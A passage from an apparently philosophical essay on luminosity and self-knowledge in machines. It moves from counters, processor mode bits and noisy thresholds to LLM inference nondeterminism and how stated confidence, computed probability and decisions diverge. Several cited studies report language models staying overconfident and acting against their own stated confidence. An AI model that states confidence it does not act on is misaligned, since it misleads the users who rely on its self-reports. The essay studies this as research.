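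A digital reader avoids this dilemma. Suppose it divides the dial into twelve sectors of 30 degrees and stores the number of the sector that contains the hand. It is in the same state at 1 degree and at 29 degrees, but a different state at 31 degrees. Its states are coarse but sharply separated, so it can know which of the twelve it is in without knowing exactly where the hand is. Stalnaker's model fits such a device better than it fits the person, except at the borders between sectors, where the circuit may not settle in time.

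Williamson's remaining objection applies to machines and people alike. A person's total state trivially carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she still has to measure it. Even if her brain contained a perfect image of a clock, she would still have to read the time from the image. An observer inside her head would not help, because that observer would have to read the image too.

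The counting machine does this extra work for its counter when it copies the top bit and acts on the copy, which requires no inner observer. But it makes no such record of most of its other bits. The model overstates what a device knows if it treats the device as knowing every state it is in, even states it cannot use.

### The same bit under another description

A machine could know that a bit has a certain value without knowing what state the bit amounts to. Philosophers call different ways of thinking of the same thing guises, or modes of presentation. Matuszkiewicz discusses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who learns about colour vision in a black-and-white room. On one view, she already knows about the experience of seeing a colour, but under a functional or neurophysiological guise. When she leaves, she comes to know the same fact under a visual guise.

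Suppose a machine's confidence consists in register R holding 1. A record that R holds 1 would then record a fact about the machine's confidence, but the machine might not use it that way. To know that it was confident, the machine would need to connect "R holds 1" with "I am confident", perhaps through a stored rule that it is confident exactly when R holds 1. Reading R does not confirm that rule. The condition could therefore be luminous when described as "R holds 1" but not when described as "I am confident".

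What a record is about may also depend on things outside the machine. Schwarz's *Stalnaker against internalism* describes Stalnaker's view that two subjects can be internal duplicates and still have different beliefs, because they are causally related to different things. Similarly, one of two identical controllers might count people in a shop while the other counts cars in a car park. A 0 in the first controller's cell may then mean that there are fewer than 128 people in the shop, and a 0 in the second's that there are fewer than 128 cars in the car park. Neither condition is luminous, because a sensor can miss a person or a car, and exact readout prevents errors only about the counter itself.

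### The privilege-mode bit

A processor's privilege mode is the best candidate for a luminous state that matters. In supervisor mode, software can use every instruction, including those that stop the processor or change its basic settings. In user mode, the processor blocks those instructions and passes control to the operating system. Ordinary programs run in user mode so that a faulty one cannot take over the machine.

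On the Motorola 68000 processor, released in 1979, one bit of the status register sets the mode, with 1 for supervisor and 0 for user. Being in supervisor mode consists in that bit being 1, so the bit and the mode cannot differ. A program can copy the register and test the bit. If an outside signal interrupts the program before it uses the result, the processor saves the register, switches to supervisor mode, and restores the old value when it returns to the program. Unless the operating system has changed the saved value, the program's record of its mode is still true when the program acts on it.

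The curiosity reply is less convincing for the mode bit, because that bit determines what the machine can do. Williamson could still answer that being in supervisor mode is more like having a key than like being in pain, and that nobody looked for a cognitive home in such conditions.

The hardware checks the mode bit before it carries out a privileged instruction, so the processor's behaviour depends on the bit even if no program ever copies it. By Stalnaker's slogan, the processor already knows its mode. If a particle flips the bit, the mode changes too, so the processor cannot be wrong about it. But error is impossible only because the processor has no separate record of its mode that could be false.

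Srinivasan describes a similar view that some philosophers hold about human self-knowledge, on which it is a conceptual truth that we are always in a position to know our own feelings. On this view, such knowledge is "no cognitive achievement" and need not be reliable as other knowledge must be. Williamson thinks that any knowledge worth the name involves some achievement. Srinivasan suggests that this disagreement may be partly verbal, but she thinks that defenders of luminosity who treat self-knowledge as ordinary knowledge are under pressure from Williamson's argument to give up luminosity, while those who keep luminosity are under pressure to accept a different picture of knowledge.

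A stored copy of the mode bit avoids this choice. The copy would be false if the circuit failed, so its accuracy depends on the hardware working correctly, and it meets the ordinary requirement that knowledge be reliable. This makes the mode luminous only in a working machine, but it doesn't require a special kind of knowledge.

Virtual machine software can run several operating systems on one processor by keeping each in user mode and imitating the privileged instructions they try to use. On the 68000, a guest operating system could detect this by reading the status register. On its successor, the 68010, reading that register is privileged, so the controlling software can intercept the attempt and return a 1 for the supervisor bit. The guest then records that it is in supervisor mode, which is true of the imitated processor but false of the physical one. An operating system that could easily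 have been a guest therefore does not know the physical processor's mode, even if every circuit works correctly.

Another state resembles the privilege mode if changing its bit, while everything else stays the same at that moment, changes the state itself. Changing the mode bit changes the mode, and changing the bit that makes a processor ignore outside signals changes whether it ignores them. But clearing a chip's overheating flag leaves the chip as hot as it was, so the machine can read the flag exactly and still be wrong about whether it is overheating.

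## What a sharp threshold does to a graded quantity

A chip's overheating flag can be wrong even if every circuit that stores and copies it works perfectly, because the chip has to measure its temperature before it can set the flag. Let x be the temperature as a fraction of the highest the chip can withstand, and suppose that the chip is overheating when x is above a threshold θ of 0.80. The machine sets the flag in three steps:

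1. A sensor measures x, and the machine stores the result as a number m. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.02, which means that about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 0.02.
2. A circuit compares m with 0.80.
3. The circuit sets the flag to 1 if m is above 0.80, and to 0 otherwise.

The same steps would work for a battery's charge, the brightness of an image or a score that stands for the machine's confidence.

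### Three conditions around one flag

It is easy to confuse three conditions here:

- The flag is up.
- The measured value m is above 0.80.
- The temperature x is above 0.80.

The machine can read the flag like any other stored bit. It can also compare m with 0.80 exactly, because m is a stored number, just as it could compare its counter with 100. On working hardware, "the flag is up" and "m is above 0.80" therefore obtain in the same cases, and both can be luminous. (A circuit that compared the voltages directly, without storing m, could also hang near the threshold.)

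The machine does not store x. If x is 0.81 and the measurement error is −0.02, then m is 0.79 and the flag stays down while the chip overheats. The sharp threshold does not prevent this, just as an exact cut-off of 100 units did not enable Srinivasan's subject to know which side of it she was on.

The margin for error comes from the measurement, not from x having many possible values. A counter also has many possible values, but it is itself the stored number, so σ is zero and "the counter is below 128" has no margin. A designer could also remove the margin for temperature by defining "overheating" as m being above 0.80. Overheating would then be luminous, but damage to the chip depends on x, not m.

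### The chance of a wrong flag

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. If x is 0.84, the flag is wrong only if m is 0.80 or less, which takes an error of at least 0.04 in the downward direction. That is two standard deviations. In general, the chance of a wrong flag is

Φ(−|x − θ| / σ),

where |x − θ| is the distance from the threshold and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ shrinks quickly as z becomes more negative.

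| x | Distance from 0.80, in standard deviations | Chance of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.81 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.82 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.84 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.86 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.90 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |

The chances of error are the same at equal distances below the threshold, where an error means raising the flag when the chip is not overheating.

At 0.81 the chip is overheating, but the flag stays down 31% of the time, and each missed reading is a counterexample to luminosity. The other 69% of the time the flag is up, but the machine still doesn't know that the chip is overheating. The chip could easily have been at 0.79, where it isn't overheating, and the flag could easily have gone up there too, so the true reading fails belief-safety.

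No row in the table has a chance of zero, because a normal distribution allows errors of any size. The width of the margin therefore depends on how improbable an error must be to stop counting as a close case. The margin extends about 0.06 above the threshold if the cutoff is one in a thousand, and about 0.095 if it is one in a million.

The formula gives the chance of a wrong flag at a given temperature, but the chance that a raised flag is wrong also depends on how often the chip is hot. Suppose the chip is at 0.76 for 99% of the time and at 0.84 for the other 1%. The flag is right 97.7% of the time at either temperature, yet about 70% of raised flags are false, because the chip spends far more time at 0.76.

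### More digits and more readings

Storing m with more digits barely reduces the error. Rounding m to the nearest 0.01 increases the standard deviation only from 0.0200 to about 0.0202. Extra digits can remove that increase, but the sensor's noise remains, so the chance of a wrong flag at 0.81 stays at about 31%.

Repeated measurement helps more. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 100 readings reduce it from 0.02 to 0.002. The chance of a wrong flag at 0.81 then falls from 31% to about 3 in 10 million, but at 0.801 it is 31%. The margin is ten times narrower, and halving it would take four times as many readings.

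Averaging also relies on the errors being independent. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.01 too high, on top of its random noise, and x is 0.795. The chip isn't overheating, but a single reading raises the flag 60% of the time, and averaging 100 readings increases that to 99.4%.

The temperature must also stay constant while the machine takes its readings. If x falls by 0.001 between one reading and the next, the average of the last 100 readings is about 0.05 too high, so it is still near 0.85 when the chip has cooled to 0.80.

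### Cautious flags and double thresholds

The machine could also move the threshold that it applies to m, but for a fixed amount of noise, reducing one kind of error near the boundary increases the other. If it raises the flag only when m is above 0.86, a chip at 0.80 sets off a false alarm 0.13% of the time, but the machine misses 84% of cases at 0.84. If it raises the flag whenever m is above 0.74, it rarely misses an overheating chip, but a chip at 0.76 sets off a false alarm 84% of the time. Manufacturers have the same problem when they test products against a specification. An ISO/IEC guide (2012) describes how to choose limits that balance the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones.

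Reporting an interval avoids many false statements. The machine could report that x is within 0.06 of m, which is true 99.7% of the time however close x is to the threshold. Asked whether the chip is overheating, it would answer yes if the whole interval is above 0.80, no if the whole interval is below, and otherwise leave the question open. At 0.84 it would leave the question open about 84% of the time. Its definite answers are much safer than the original flag, but overheating is still not luminous, because the chip can overheat without the machine giving an answer.

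Engineers often use two thresholds to stop a flag from flickering, an arrangement called hysteresis. With a single threshold and x at exactly 0.80, the flag changes after about half of all readings. If the flag instead goes up only when m is above 0.84 and comes down only when m is below 0.76, it changes after about 2% of readings.

The drawback of hysteresis is that the flag depends on the past, so the same x between the two thresholds can go with either flag state. Even with a perfect sensor, a chip that has warmed from 0.70 to 0.81 has its flag down, while one that has cooled from 0.90 to 0.81 has its flag up. Both chips are overheating, but only one is flagged. The flag records exactly whether m was last above 0.84 or last below 0.76, which the machine can always know, but this is a fact about earlier readings.

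### An exact reading of an inexact fact

Halpern's logic of vagueness models the difference between m and x in general terms by dividing each possible world into an objective part and a subjective part. For the coffee-tasting robot, the objective part is the number of grains of sugar in the cup, and the subjective part includes the sensor reading and the robot's rule for making reports. The robot never confuses one subjective state with another, so its reading is exact, but the same cup can produce different readings.

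Halpern mentions three possible reasons for this. The sensor may be unreliable, several sweet cups may have dulled the robot's perception, or the robot may read a 1 when its sensor registers 2. Exact readout prevents only the misreading.

The logic has two operators:

- Rφ means that the agent reports φ. It is true when φ holds in every plausible world in which the agent has its present subjective state.
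- Dφ means that φ is definitely true. It holds when φ is true in every world with the same objective part.

DRφ therefore means that the agent would report φ on any reading the facts could produce. In Halpern's example, an agent judges whether someone is tall, where "tall" means above a threshold height t*. Suppose the agent's estimate is never off by more than α/2. The agent reports "tall" only if its estimate is at least t* + α/2, because a lower estimate could come from someone who is not tall. The estimate is certain to be that high only if the true height is at least t* + α.

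If the chip's measurement error never exceeds 0.06, a machine that reports overheating only when it cannot be wrong needs an m of at least 0.86. It is certain to get one only when x reaches 0.92. So in a band 0.12 wide, from 0.80 to 0.92, the chip is overheating but the machine might not report it.

Williamson's operator for "clearly true" requires a statement to hold in every world within a distance α. Halpern proves that in the height example "clearly tall" and "the agent would definitely report tall" pick out the same people. In Halpern's model, the margin comes from the loose connection between facts and readings, and the agent always knows its own reading perfectly. He suggests that a statement φ is vague if it can be true when DRφ ("the agent would definitely report φ") is false. If the truth of φ depends only on the objective part of the world, this is also a failure of luminosity,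 with reporting in place of knowing.

Halpern uses the robot to dispute one of Williamson's assumptions. Williamson describes someone who looks at a crowd and can't tell exactly how many people are in it. He assumes she knows that if there are exactly n people, she does not know that there are not exactly n − 1. The robot's sensor can be off by up to four grains, so a cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 2, which normally means 20 to 29 grains, but a cup with 15 cannot. If the robot knows how its sensor works and gets a reading of 2 from a cup with 16 grains, it knows that there are not exactly 15.

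The robot can therefore know that there are at least 16 grains when there are exactly 16, so Margin is false for this condition. The condition is still not luminous, because the same cup may give a reading of 1, which is compatible with far fewer grains. A reading of at least 2 is guaranteed only when there are 24 or more grains. The failure of Margin left room for luminosity in the noiseless counting machine, but when there is noise, luminosity can fail even where Margin does not hold.

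### Near-ties between words

Large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are a measured case of a threshold applied to a noisy quantity. At each step the program computes a score for every token it could write next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the program always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same request gets the same answer if the scores are the same each time. Let x be the lead one token would have over its closest rival if the program did its arithmetic without rounding. The choice between them depends on whether x is above or below zero.

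The noise here comes from rounding. Computers usually store such scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>. The result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

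Thinking Machines Lab found that answers vary mainly because servers process requests from many users together, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences pass from one layer of the model to the next until they affect a token. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish is often blamed, but it is not the main cause, since a GPU that repeats the usual calculations on the same batch of requests gets exactly the same bits. Fixing the random seed does not help either, because the seed controls only the randomness of sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

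Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large Qwen model from Alibaba. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they gave Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

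These flips are rare at any one step. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that changing the batch altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models, counting only steps before the texts had diverged. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50.

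Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared its token choices at 32,640 steps. The choice changed at 62 steps, and at each of them the leading token was ahead by less than 0.05. Only 4.3% of all steps had such a small lead. The formula with Φ is only a rough guide to these flips because the errors are not independent random draws. The same batch always produces the same error, and in the 16-bit formats that most servers use, about half of the leads did not change at all.

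A single different word can change all the text after it, because the model continues from its own output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. When they compared two runs, "know" was more probable than "have" in one (49.75% to 43.91%), and "have" was more probable than "know" in the other (46.65% to 46.64%).

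Finer steps are a much better repair here than they were for the temperature sensor, because the coarse steps are themselves the source of the noise. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three number formats on the same model:

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Typical change in the lead | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.084 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.011 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |

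The margin is thousands of times narrower with float32, but it still exists. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that three types of GPU still computed slightly different scores when a standard method did all the arithmetic in float32. The GPUs usually produced the same tokens only because the differences were rarely large enough to change which token scored highest.

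Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training a model to have larger leads. This reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points. The remaining flips happened at the same typical lead as before, so training had moved some steps away from the boundary without narrowing the margin around it. A digital circuit does better because it is designed to keep voltages out of the gap between the ranges for 0 and 1, while nothing prevents two tokens from having nearly equal scores.

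### What a fixed order repairs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the computer always adds the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new calculations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a server's output fell by up to 52%.

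Chu and colleagues reduce this work by rechecking a token only when its lead is small. On two of their models, this made every text repeatable with rechecks at 15% to 19% of steps. The reasoning model needed rechecks at almost half of its steps. They chose each model's cut-off by trial, so the result does not prove that no flip can occur at a larger lead.

An order of addition that doesn't depend on batch size can still depend on the number of GPUs. When several GPUs share the work of a single layer, each adds up part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs regroups the parts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, tested an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in 12 set-ups. With ordinary software, the set-ups gave an average of 12 different answers to a competition problem. Making the order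 independent of batch size alone still left nearly eight. When Zhang and colleagues also made it independent of the number of GPUs, all 12 set-ups gave the same answer, but responses took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary software.

Different types of GPU also do parts of the arithmetic differently. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic and used only operations whose rounding a published standard specifies. The model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, then gave identical bits on three types of GPU in every test. Their method does not cover the attention calculations, which combine information from different parts of the text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate GPUs of the same type agreed bit for bit when they used the same software, number format and division of work.

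A test can also miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made no difference to their small model on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the lead at more than half of the steps.

When the order is fixed and the hardware and software stay the same, the machine can learn from one run how the server always answers a given prompt. It could not learn this from one run while its answer depended on other people's requests.

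Fixing the order of calculation does not show which token would have won without rounding, since another fixed order might have produced "New York City" every time. Chu and colleagues require only that their checking program give the same result whenever it repeats a calculation. Repetition would therefore never reveal the program's error, just as it would not reveal the error of the sensor that always reads 0.01 too high. With the ordinary software, the eight unusual answers in 1,000 were evidence of a near-tie, and the fixed order removes that evidence. The program can still read the lead between its stored scores exactly, and could treat any lead smaller than the usual rounding error as a tie. But the stored lead also contains rounding error, so the new cut-off has a margin of error too.

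## Whether confidence inherits a margin for error

The lead that one token has over its rivals looks like a measure of how confident a language model is, and a program can read the stored lead exactly. A critic could accept this, and accept that registers are luminous, but argue that exact readout does not help with the states that matter:

1. States that matter, such as confidence, are graded abstractions over the machine's computation.
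2. Because such a state is graded, some cases in which it obtains are close to cases in which it does not.
3. Near the boundary, the machine's self-ascriptions vary little from case to case, or are sometimes wrong.
4. Therefore some true self-ascriptions have false ones in close cases.
5. A true self-ascription is not knowledge if the machine makes the same one falsely in a close case.
6. Therefore the machine is sometimes in such a state without being in a position to know it.

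We can call this the inheritance argument because it implies that confidence inherits a margin for error from being graded and abstract. Premise 5 is belief-safety, and premise 2 is true even of the counter, which goes from 127 to 128 in a single tick. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, and on whether premise 1 gives us any reason to believe it.

### An abstraction that arithmetic settles

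Suppose 1,000 registers each hold a whole number from 0 to 1,000, representing a value from 0 to 1 in thousandths. The condition "the mean of these 1,000 registers exceeds 0.8" is graded, since the mean can have about a million different values and can cross 0.8 in tiny steps. It is also abstract, since no single register determines whether the condition holds, and a vast number of different contents give the same mean.

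The machine can still check exactly whether the condition is met by adding up the registers and comparing the total with 800,000. The sum is exact because whole numbers need no rounding and the total never exceeds 1,000,000, which fits in 20 bits. When the total is 800,001, the condition is met and the machine records that it is. If one register then drops by a thousandth, the total falls to 800,000, the condition is no longer met, and the record changes. On working hardware that keeps the registers fixed during the sum, the condition is luminous and has no margin for error.

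Premise 1 therefore does not support premise 3. A program can exactly compute many conditions that have a complex dependence on many stored values. The overheating chip had a margin for error because its stored number stood for a temperature, whereas the mean of the registers doesn't stand for anything else.

### Close cases without noise

Premise 3 might seem to depend on noise, as the overheating flag did, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. If its self-ascription is right once, it is right every time the program gets that input.

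But close cases include slightly different situations as well as exact repetitions. A stopped clock has no noise, yet someone who looks at it at the one minute when it is right does not know the time, because it would have shown the same time a minute later. A machine can fail in the same way if its state and its self-ascription depend differently on the input, because a slight change in input may then change the state but not the self-ascription.

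For a language model, the slight change may be just a change in wording. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that confidence about the world should be the same for any two wordings with the same meaning, so a measure that varies between them partly reflects something else. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice answers across paraphrases of the same sentence. It measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The steadiest models stayed below 0.15, but a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.5 and the Dolly models exceeded 1. All of these are small, older models.

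A prompt's wording can affect a model's behavior as well as its probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 27B to withhold any answer if its confidence was below a set level. With their first wording, the model withheld fewer than 5% of answers until the required level reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model withheld more than 80% of answers when the required level was 100%.

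Confidence stated in words seems less sensitive. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that its average robustness score is 0.986 when the request for an answer is reworded and 0.913 when the request for a confidence rating is reworded. Smaller models were less consistent.

Training is another possible source of close cases. Developers usually present the training examples in a random order, so a model could easily have ended up with slightly different weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. With those weights, it might have made the same self-ascription falsely. It is less clear that such cases should count, because a model with other weights is arguably a different subject. We also do not usually deny that a person knows something because a slightly different upbringing would have made her wrong about it. Different wordings do not raise this problem, because the same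 model receives both wordings.

### Where the margin enters

A proxy is an exactly computable quantity that stands for a state such as confidence. A margin for error arises when a proxy does not constitute what it stands for and the two can differ in close cases. The mean of the registers constitutes the condition it determines, so the two cannot differ. The one-bit cell in the counting machine does not constitute the counter's value, but on working hardware the copying circuit makes the two agree in every close case. Nothing comparable guarantees that a proxy for confidence agrees with confidence.

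Exact readout ensures only that the machine reads the proxy correctly. Srinivasan notes that someone may be able to tell the sound of French from that of German without being in a position to know that what she hears is French. Similarly, a machine can tell a stored 0.80 from a stored 0.81 without being in a position to know which of them, if either, amounts to being confident.

The inheritance argument therefore works for some states and fails for others, and premise 1 does not determine which. For confidence, the outcome depends on what confidence consists in. There are three main candidates:

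- **The computed probability.** A language model turns its scores into probabilities for the possible next tokens. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, its computed probability is the probability of that letter. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens, and *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the result depends on the rule and can be distorted by the answer's phrasing and length.
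- **The stated confidence.** This is the number or phrase that the model produces when someone asks how confident it is.
- **The readiness to act.** This is the model's disposition to give the answer when a mistake would be costly, or to stake a lot on it. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot with fictional money, models bet coins on their predictions. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and very small bets were much less reliable.

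Readiness to act is closest to confidence in Williamson's sense, which is a matter of reliance.

### One answer with three readings

Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and its answer is 1932. It can submit this answer or withhold it. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and withholding scores zero.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, submitting it earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.80. In general, when a wrong answer loses λ points, the expected score for answering is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. We can call the model confident if p is above this threshold, or if the model submits the answer.

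| | "In what year did the bridge open?" | "When did the bridge open?" |
|---|---|---|
| Computed probability of "1932" | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Decision | submits the answer | withholds the answer |

With the first wording, the model would gain an average of 0.15 points by answering if the computed probability is right, and lose an average of 0.5 if the stated confidence is right. The model answers, so it is confident by its computed probability and its decision, but not by its statement.

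Suppose that confidence consists in readiness to act at these stakes, and that the machine records itself as confident whenever the computed probability is above 0.80. With the first wording, the record is true. If only the wording changes, to the second, the machine makes the same record but it is false, even though every bit is correct. If the two wordings are close cases, the true record fails belief-safety. Basing the record on stated confidence would not solve the problem, because the machine would then fail to record that the model was confident with the first wording.

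### How far the three diverge in practice

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts of where a model's stated confidence comes from. In the first-order account, it is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. In the second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of the answer that draws on partly different information. If the first-order account were true, stated confidence would be a kind of copy of the computed probability, and any difference between them would be a copying error.

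The way these models work does not guarantee such a copy. After each step, the program normally passes the chosen token to the next step without its probability. Later steps have access to other intermediate results, but nothing makes the model use the stored probability when it produces a sentence about its confidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) makes the similar point that a system can be sensitive to its own errors without this sensitivity shaping its judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

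*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 models on 10 tasks and found little agreement on individual questions. Agreement tended to be better on easier tasks and in stronger base models, but models trained to follow instructions often remained overconfident.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran 2026) measured all three candidates on the same questions. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a later decision. Kumaran then showed the model its answer, and the model either committed to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran tested four models that answer directly, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four that reason at length first, including Kimi K2 and a preview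 of Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from four benchmarks and ranged from factual questions to expert-level problems.

He scored each measure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. The score is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen pair in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, stated confidence scored on average 0.16 higher for whether the model kept its answer than for whether the answer was right. The computed probability showed no reliable difference between the two.

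This could still fit a first-order account if stated confidence were a noisy copy of the computed probability and the model based its decision on the copy. Kumaran tested this in the four direct models by removing the part of stated confidence that the computed probability could predict. The remainder should then have been only noise, but it still predicted the later decision, with a median score of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than guessing, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain information about the later decision that the computed probability lacks.

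Other experiments show models failing to act on their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues told ten models how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 0 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. Neither their stated confidence nor their rate of abstaining changed much as the penalty rose. The clearest results came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With a penalty of 10 or more, answering improves the expected score only if confidence is above 91%. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, yet it usually answered, and its decisions matched this rule only 26% of the time. Across the ten models, the match rate ranged from 12% to 62%. All ten would have scored better if a simple program had applied the rule to their stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

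These results are compatible with Kumaran's because the two experiments tested different things. Kumaran kept the stakes fixed and found that models more often kept the answers they had rated highly. Wang and colleagues changed the stakes and found that the models did not adjust. A model can keep its 90% answers more often than its 70% answers without taking the stakes into account. Its stated confidence would then help to predict which answers it keeps, but not whether it would keep one of them at higher stakes.

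Readiness to act can also change while stated confidence stays almost the same. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked LLM agents about outcomes they could not predict and gave them varying amounts of fabricated evidence. With a full panel of evidence, the agents committed to a prediction 48 percentage points more often than with none, but their stated probability was only about 3 points further from 50%. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found mismatches between stated belief and chosen action in a game with hidden information. It also describes work by Pal and colleagues (2025) in which models' actions often contradicted their stated confidence when they placed bets, used software tools or faced a user who challenged their answer.

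### Evidence that better models are more consistent

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a large divergence. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under various rules. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out responses.

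For the most capable models, it could. It ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of responses correctly, and the model's answer to one direct request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the detailed comparison, also came closest to applying the decision rules it was given. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

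The gap between stated confidence and action may therefore be shrinking as models improve, since many of the models that Kumaran and Wang's team tested are older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra. But a smaller gap only narrows the margin for error without removing it. The strong models' decisions came closer to switching at a single threshold but were still not perfectly predictable, so a self-ascription based on stated confidence could still be wrong near that threshold. Smolin and Wilder also did not test the computed probability, the candidate a machine can read most directly.

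They also found variation within a single model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Each model chose its words partly at random, so it could easily have reasoned differently. If stated confidence is a proxy for what the model would believe about the case in general, a single answer may be unrepresentative.

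### Defining confidence as the computed probability

A defender of luminosity could avoid all this by defining confidence in an answer as the computed probability. Then "confidence is above 0.80" would be like the condition about the mean of 1,000 registers. The machine could settle it exactly, and it would be luminous on working hardware. Rounding would not introduce error, because the rounded value in memory would be the confidence itself rather than an approximation of it.

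This definition needs to specify which computed probability it means. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five models had already given to questions from four datasets and recalculated each answer's probability after different introductory text. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating. The chance that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%. Because the order of the answers changed, no simple rescaling can convert one set of probabilities into the other.

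A defender can choose the probability that the program computed when it produced the answer, and fix a rule for combining token probabilities. This gives a definite number, but the number would have been different if the instructions had asked for the same answer in other words. That will seem odd to someone who thinks of confidence as an attitude to the answer, though people's confidence also depends on how a question is put.

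The more serious problem is that the computed probability may not predict what the system relies on. In Kumaran's four direct models, the computed probability was by far the best predictor of whether an answer was right. But in predicting whether the model would keep or withdraw an answer, its unique contribution was a median of 11% of the predictive information, compared with 34% for stated confidence. Most of the rest was shared between the measures. In the reasoning models, the computed probability added almost nothing to stated confidence. Kumaran warns that the comparison is less fair there, because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer captures only part of it.

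Kumaran and colleagues' earlier experiment gives a sense of how wide the resulting margin could be. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then asked them again with the option of withholding an answer. They adjusted the probabilities from the first round to match the model's actual accuracy, and fitted a curve to its decisions in the second. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or withhold at a probability of about 77%, but the change from one to the other was gradual:

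| Computed probability | Chance that GPT-4o withholds its answer |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 62% |
| 0.77 | 50% |
| 0.87 | 38% |
| 0.97 | 27% |

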